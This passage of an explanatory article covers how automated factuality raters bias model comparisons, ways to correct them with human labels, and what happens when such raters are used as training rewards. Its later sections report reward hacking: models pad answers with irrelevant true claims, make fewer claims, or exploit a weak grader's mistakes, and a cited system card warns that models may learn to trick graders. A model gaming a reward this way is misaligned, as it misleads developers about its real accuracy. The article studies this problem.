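| Right on the judge's 80 and 5 others | 85 | 95 |
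| Right on the judge's 80 and 15 others | 95 | 85 |

The better model loses marks because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to score ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not completely reversed, even though the judge was right on 79% of the questions. A rater that looks up evidence is less exposed to this problem than one that relies on its training alone, but it could still mark down a model whose answer draws on a newer study than the search returned.

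### Correcting the reported rate

If a developer knows a rater's error rates, the bias is easy to remove. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and statisticians use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with newer methods. It reverses the earlier formula:

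true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the model with a reported rate of 8.75%, this gives (8.75% − 5%) / 0.75 = 5%. It gives 2.5% for the successor, so the developer can see that the error rate has halved. Few developers make such a correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as combining several prompts.

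In practice, the developer has to estimate the two error rates from claims that people have also checked, and a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected figure. If people have checked 100 true and 100 false claims, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected 5% would run from zero to about 10%, even with unlimited labels from the rater. An interval this wide is still more useful than a precise but wrong figure, because it shows that the data cannot separate the two versions of the model.

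Estimating the rater's error rates once and using them for every model would save a lot of work. It would also help with comparisons, since subtracting one model's reported rate from another's cancels out the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the rater's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct.

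If the rater's error rates differ between models, using the same rates to correct every model's score can make the comparison worse. In the earlier example, the rater catches only 60% of the third model's errors. Correcting that model's reported 8.3% as if the rater caught 80% gives 4.4%, but the true figure is 6%. The model still wrongly ranks above the one with 5% false claims, and its apparent lead grows from 0.45 to 0.6 percentage points.

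*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with simulations and with two AI judges that marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fiedler summarises each judge's quality by *J*, which equals *c* − *f* in the formulas above. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

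| Subject and judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. One biology comparison that used shared error rates put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. In maths, Mistral Large's uncorrected marks also put the wrong model ahead, by 4.6 points, when the other model was actually 0.3 points more accurate.

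Fiedler advises developers to report *J* for each model and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals for both. This requires human labels for every model, so developers save much less labeling than if they assumed that the models share error rates. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that doesn't prove the error rates are equal, since the interval may be wide only because people checked few answers.

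### Adding a few human labels to many automated ones

Another remedy measures the rater's bias on each model directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference*, published in *Science* in November 2023, give a general method for combining a large number of machine predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. For an error rate, the basic version is simple:

estimate = rater's rate on all claims + (people's rate − rater's rate) on the claims that people checked

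Suppose the rater flags 8.75% of a model's 100,000 claims, and experts check a random 2,000 of them. The experts find 100 false claims (5%), while the rater flagged 175 of the same 2,000 (8.75%). The rater's rate is 3.75 points too high, and subtracting this from its overall figure gives 5%. The developer doesn't need to know how many false alarms the rater raised or how many errors it missed.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for any prediction system, although a poor one makes them wider. They tested the method on problems where they knew the answer. They needed 189 images labelled by people to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the predictions. They needed 21 trusted measurements instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015. In all their tests, treating the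 predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

The savings are smaller for a model that rarely makes mistakes. The table shows roughly how many claims people would have to check to estimate the 5% error rate to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, if the developer had unlimited labels from the rater in the example:

| Method | Claims checked by people |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1,800 |
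| Correcting the reported rate with estimated error rates | 3,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 2,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted version | 1,200 |

Two of the methods need more human work than ignoring the rater. The correction takes many human checks because the developer has to estimate the false-alarm rate very precisely, although one set of checks could serve several models if the rater's error rates were the same for all of them. In basic prediction-powered inference, the rater's many false alarms make the estimate more uncertain. The weighted version fixes this by relying less on the rater when its labels are less informative, and here it gives the rater's adjustment a weight of about 0.45. With the best weight, it never does worse than using human labels alone.

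The human-checked claims should come from the same model and the same kinds of prompt as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can otherwise be biased, for example when people checked claims from an older model that made more mistakes. A developer can adjust for some of these differences, but should usually expect to pay for ten sets of human labels to compare ten models.

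### How many human labels can a rater save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the correct labels no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A developer who would have needed 1,800 human labels will still need at least 900, even with unlimited automated ones. The proof assumes that people check a random sample, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time.

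The rater in the running example meets this condition. It labels 94.25% of the model's claims correctly, and 95% of the model's claims are true. With the weighted method, each human label is worth about 1.5 labels, which is below the limit of two.

The same rater saves less human labeling as the model improves. With the rater, each human label is as informative as about 1.9 labels without it when 10% of the model's claims are false, 1.3 when 2.5% are false, and 1.1 when 1% are false. At 1%, the rater would reduce the human work by only a tenth, because most of its flags are false alarms and do little to help the developer find the real errors.

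Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest that the limit also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. On MMLU and a set of chatbot conversations, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. The exception was on MMLU, when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the saving slightly.

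A rater can exceed the limit if checking claims is much easier than generating them. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four labels instead of two. This is realistic when the rater has the source document and the model wrote from memory. It is harder when the model has searched the web and gets 95% of its claims right, because the rater must be wrong on fewer than one claim in twenty. The rater in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong on about one in eight claims.

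Dorner and colleagues point out that the proof also applies to crowd workers. If a majority of workers is less accurate than the model, their labels have the same limit. A rater that beats them may therefore be the better of two sources that both save little expert time, which is a weaker reason to use it than the original argument implies.

### Do factuality raters rank models as people do?

The most favourable evidence comes from the TREC evaluation that Thakur and colleagues analysed. GPT-4o and the unaided human judges gave the same label to only 56% of sentence-passage pairs, but they ranked the 45 submitted systems similarly. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings match, was above 0.79. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

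GPT-4o's scores were still higher than the human judges'. With full support counted as 1 and partial support as a half, GPT-4o's scores averaged 64% in the unaided group, while the human judges' averaged 53%. This difference had little effect on the ranking because it applied broadly across systems. The systems were also far apart, with more than 20 points between the first and the sixteenth in one of Thakur and colleagues' published rankings. Ranking close competitors would have been a harder test. Even so, GPT-4o and the human judges put about 100 of the 990 possible pairs in opposite orders, and some of those pairs probably matter to someone choosing between systems.

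Godbole and Jia's results are less encouraging. They compared pairs of systems on eight datasets and checked whether the rater and the human labels agreed about which differences were statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained for this task, got 20% wrong. The raters either missed a significant difference or showed one that the human labels did not. No rater showed a significant difference in the opposite direction from a significant difference in the human labels.

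This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could not have revealed many reversals, because no dataset had more than six systems and most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate. The study shows that raters with similar overall accuracy can disagree about which improvements are real. Its percentages may not apply to newer raters, since the ones it tested are several generations old.

Public leaderboards raise the same problem on a larger scale. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, uses a small rater called HHEM to rank models by how often their summaries contain unsupported information. By 2025, the ranking covered more than 130 models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found that HHEM's balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8% across four datasets. That is a *J* of 0.32, so a real difference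 of 3 points between two models would appear as about 1 point. HHEM's accuracy could differ on the leaderboard's own articles, and one of the four datasets consists of articles on which HHEM and other raters had often disagreed.

Tamber and colleagues built a better rater by giving it human labels as examples. For each summary, the rater receives people's notes on nine other models' summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the difficult dataset, compared with 68.8% for the best result without such examples. This is another way to get more out of a few human labels, but it only works on articles that people have already annotated. Developers can test new models on those articles as long as the articles still represent what they want to measure.

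The rater's estimate of the overall error rate was also close to the human one. It flagged 56% of the 750 summaries, and people found unwanted errors in 53%. The agreement is partly luck, since the rater missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors but flagged 99 others, which roughly offset the misses. People had marked 38 of those 99 as questionable and 34 as containing only true information that the article lacked. The other 27 were faithful.

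The human standard also depends on what a developer counts as an error. The error rate based on human labels rises from 53% to 73% if it includes questionable summaries and those with true but unsupported additions. A model that often adds correct background knowledge would do well under the narrower definition and badly under the broader one, so a rater can agree with the human ranking of models under one definition but not the other.

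### When the argument holds

Beating crowd workers is enough reason to switch to an automated rater if the developer would otherwise have used crowd labels and wants to rank models that differ widely in factuality. The rater has to beat the crowd setup the developer would have used, which may be a majority vote of five practised workers rather than one beginner's label. Its error rates must also be similar enough across the compared models that they don't change the ranking.

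That last condition is the hardest to check. Even if the rater catches about 80% of 100 human-checked false claims from each of two models, the difference between its catch rates is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Developers should also compare the rater's false-alarm rates on true claims from each model.

Beating crowd workers is not enough to show that a rater can compare models a few points apart or support a statement such as "our new model makes half as many errors". The developer also needs correct human labels on a random sample of each model's claims, and should use them to adjust the rater's figures and report the remaining uncertainty. A developer who can't afford that many labels can still use the rater to find claims worth checking, but should treat its ranking of close competitors as provisional.

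## Does a rater stay accurate on newer models and when models are trained against it?

Comparing a rater with human annotators shows how accurate it was on one set of texts from particular models. That result may not hold for later models, which can write different texts or make different mistakes. It also may not hold once developers train a model to score well with the rater, because this training favours errors the rater misses.

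### When the texts change

A rater can become less accurate without changing if newer models make different kinds of errors. For example, a rater might catch 90% of simple errors, such as wrong dates, but only 50% of errors in combining several sources. If four-fifths of a model's errors are simple, the rater catches 82% of them overall. If a newer model avoids most simple errors, so that they make up only a fifth of its total, the same rater catches 58%.

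Huang and colleagues found that SAFE, which beat freelancers on biographies, correctly labelled little more than half of the claims in research reports. The reports are both longer and harder than biographies, so the result doesn't show which difference matters more.

A stronger rater's accuracy may vary less between subjects. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had AI graders check answers against lists of criteria, then compared the graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

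Testing whether a rater gets worse on newer models would require running it unchanged on successive models and collecting new human labels each time. The available evidence is less direct. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a method that detects unsupported statements partly from the internal activity of a second model as it reads the text. On answers from six models, the method scored 0.866 for the two proprietary models and 0.913 for the four open ones, where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this gap to the models' error rates, which ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, rather than to who built them.

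Pooling all six models gave a score of 0.924, higher than the 0.896 average of their separate scores. When error rates differ this much, a detector can raise its pooled score just by distinguishing models that make many errors from those that make few. The training examples also came from all six models, so the test doesn't measure how well the method would work on a new one. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning such detectors on one dataset and testing them on another. Raters that search for evidence may transfer better, but developers also choose these raters' prompts and thresholds using particular texts.

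Newer models do not always make fewer errors. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to compare two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models' precision was 10 and 13 percentage points lower. Nobody checked the claims by hand, so part of the gap could come from how VeriScore handles reasoning models' writing style.

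### Judges and models that make similar mistakes

A rater may also be more lenient towards models that share its misconceptions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with nine AI judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

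The researchers measured the similarity between a judge and a model with a measure related to kappa that bases chance agreement on how accurate the two are. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and make independent mistakes, they will give the same answer to about 65% of questions. If they actually match on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

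All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. But controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right on 41% of questions in the multiple-choice version and the Llama model on 51%.

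These judges worked from memory, so the effect is probably smaller for a rater that looks up evidence. It may not disappear, because a rater and a model can misread the same web page in the same way. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A developer who picks a rater from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

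The extreme case is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies it on open-ended tasks and describes parallel research as focusing on tasks such as mathematics. Neither type of task is close to checking claims against retrieved evidence, so Goel and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to factuality raters, even though their judges had no evidence.

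The problem could affect published factuality results. For one set of tests in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used its o3 model, with web browsing, to grade claims by several models, including o3 itself. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. The real improvement was larger than reported if o3 was too lenient with its own claims, but smaller if o3 overlooked mistakes that gpt-5-thinking had in common with it. Human labels on a sample of claims from both models would help settle this.

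### How a rater's verdicts become a reward

Developers use a rater in training by turning its verdicts into a reward, a score that training adjusts the model to increase. An early example is FactAlign, which Huang and Chen published in 2024.

The model being trained first answers a set of factual questions. A rater built on GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each answer into statements, searches Wikipedia up to twice per statement, and labels each statement supported or not supported. An answer counts as good if its factual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.75. Full recall requires 100 supported statements. A sentence counts as good only if all its statements are supported. Training then makes the good answers and sentences more likely and the others less likely.

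The labels soon go out of date because they describe answers from an earlier version of the model, so Huang and Chen repeated the cycle three times with new questions and answers. With the small model Gemma 2B, the F1 score rose from 61.7 before training to 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three.

Most of this gain came from longer answers. The average number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. These averages imply that unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to 28. The trained model would probably suit readers who want more information, but perhaps not those who want fewer false statements.

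Huang and Chen scored the trained model with much the same automated procedure that had labelled its training data. They justified relying on automated raters by citing earlier studies in which the raters' results correlated well with human judgments. But those studies covered text from models not trained against this rater.

More recent methods run the rater during training, so it scores every new answer before the model is updated again. Some also reward the reasoning that comes before the answer. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks each reasoning sentence against evidence, and the average verdict becomes part of the reward.

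### Fewer claims, or easier ones

A model can raise its factuality score without becoming more truthful, a problem known as reward hacking. If the reward measures only precision, the simplest way to raise it is to make fewer claims. In a comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per answer. Its training had rewarded short answers to short questions.

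Adding a reward for detail encourages a different shortcut, in which the model includes true statements that don't answer the question. In early experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

They designed a reward to discourage both shortcuts:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *R*

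Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. *R* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two terms count. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original:

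| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

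The version with the highest precision produced the least preferred answers. Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated its scores. Adding the relevance term instead of the detail term made the answers slightly better than the original model's, with little loss of precision. They chose this version as their main model.

Padding answers with true claims can't explain the whole improvement, because the number of unsupported claims per answer also fell by half in the main model. Either the model made fewer false claims or it learned to make false claims that VeriScore counts as supported.

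The relevance term only weakly deters a model from padding short answers with irrelevant claims. If an answer has ten claims, six of them supported, its first term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 26/31, or 0.84, although the answer still contains four unsupported claims. The gain of 0.29 is much larger than the 0.1 the model would lose if the judge preferred the original model's answer. For an answer with 40 claims, 28 of them supported, adding five true but irrelevant claims gains only about 0.03, so the 0.1 penalty is enough to deter padding.

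Amatya and colleagues retrained the same base model with Chen and colleagues' reward and with four other methods. None of the five substantially improved factuality on a common set of tests. Precision on biographies was 35.1% before training and 34.2% after training with Chen and colleagues' reward. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise of 21 points on a similar set of biographies. This result is weak evidence against their method, because the new run used only about a tenth as much training as the original.

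In the retrained model, 36% of biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. Their figures show that the reward allows hacking, but they don't show that training caused it, because the share was between 36% and 46% for all the models that answered at length.

Other reward designs are meant to remove the incentive to pad answers. For comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a reward based on a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. Irrelevant true claims earn nothing extra under this rule, but false claims that the documents don't mention aren't penalized. For a medical model, *Baichuan-M3* (2026) weights claims to limit the effect of redundant ones and makes the penalty for false claims depend on how well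 the model did the medical task.

### Claims that the rater wrongly accepts

A better reward formula doesn't help when the rater's verdicts are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, even when the models' own reasoning shows uncertainty, because doing so earns a high reward. The warning comes from a section on deception and applies to graders in general, but training can reward a model for exploiting a rater's mistakes even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

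Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and the rater accepts 760 of the 800 true claims and 40 of the 200 false ones. If training teaches the model to make only the kinds of claim that the rater accepts, 5% of its claims will be false (40 / 800), down from 20%. But the measured error rate will be zero, because the rater accepts all the false claims that remain.

In this extreme example, the rater was good enough to improve the model but became useless for measuring the result. Comparing the rater with people before training would have correctly shown that it caught 80% of false claims at that point.

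An automated rater could be more accurate than crowd workers and still be a worse training reward, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes them easier for a model to exploit. A careless crowd worker overlooks different errors each time, so a model can't learn which false claims will pass. But crowd workers also have predictable weaknesses, such as being swayed by an assertive tone, so they won't always be the better reward.

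### What happened to two graders during training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to reward each answer for the criteria it met. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect training.

With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also checked the model every 25 training steps, looking at criteria that the grader had just started to credit. The table shows what share of these new credits all three panel members rejected:

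| Subject and grader | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

The rejected share can rise even if the weak grader makes no more mistakes than before. If it wrongly credits 20 new criteria in every period while correct new credits fall from 30 to 10, the rejected share rises from 40% to 67%. The widening gap between the reward and the panel's score is better evidence that the reward had stopped measuring quality. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training.

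Both graders made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred things the answers had not stated, or credited passages that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A factuality rater could plausibly make the same mistakes when comparing a claim with a source.

Factual correctness fell even with the strong grader. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. In the comparison without the criteria, the trained model's answers scored about a point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the answers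 were longer and contained more incorrect claims.

These graders checked whole answers against criteria, so the percentages may not apply to raters that check individual facts. The panel also consisted of AI models, which may make some of the same mistakes as the graders. The experiment is still a strong warning, because both graders looked usable before training. The weak one agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria, about as often as OpenAI's factuality grader agreed with its human checkers.

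### Checking the rater after training

Having people check the trained model's answers is the most direct way to find out whether a rater is still accurate. Chen and colleagues did not do this, citing the cost, which was about $4 per answer in Min and colleagues' study. At that price, checking 100 answers each from the original and trained models would cost $800. Checking answers against the web would cost more than the Wikipedia checks behind the $4 estimate, but even several times $800 is modest for a project that trained its model on dozens of high-end processors.

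Chen and colleagues used different language models to run VeriScore in training and in the final evaluation, so their model is less likely to have scored well by learning one language model's quirks. But both versions split answers into claims and check them against Google results, so both could count a false claim as supported if the search results are misleading.

The human checks should include many claims that the rater accepts, because training pushes the remaining errors into that group. If experts check 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and find no errors, the developer can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted claims are false. In the example with 1,000 claims, experts doing the same check would find about 15 false claims, showing that the reported error rate of zero was wrong.

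Hidden test claims can reduce the expert work needed to measure how many errors the rater catches. The claims must be new for each model and made by altering sentences from its own answers, because old ones reflect an earlier model's style and may have leaked into training data. Researchers still need to check the rater on the model's natural mistakes.

The labels for the final check should also be separate from those used to develop the rater. If experts find that the rater accepts a certain kind of false claim, the developer can use their labels to rewrite its instructions. Checking whether the revised rater is accurate on other claims then requires a new sample, preferably from a model trained with the revised rater.

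Amatya and colleagues' audit comes close to this kind of check. Two researchers labelled 50 claims from each of six models, five of them trained for factuality, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Their 84% agreement rate combines all six models, so the rate for any one of them could be lower. With 50 claims, a single model's rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to detect a moderate decline.

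A single check at the end of training may also come too late. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak grader, the reward was still near its peak when training ended, although the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They propose a cheaper warning sign based on how the model answers when it is given the grading criteria. If those answers also become likely when the model isn't given the criteria, it is still learning to meet them. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. A developer could use it to decide when to pay for human checks, but it would need testing on factuality rewards, which don't come with a list of criteria for each question.
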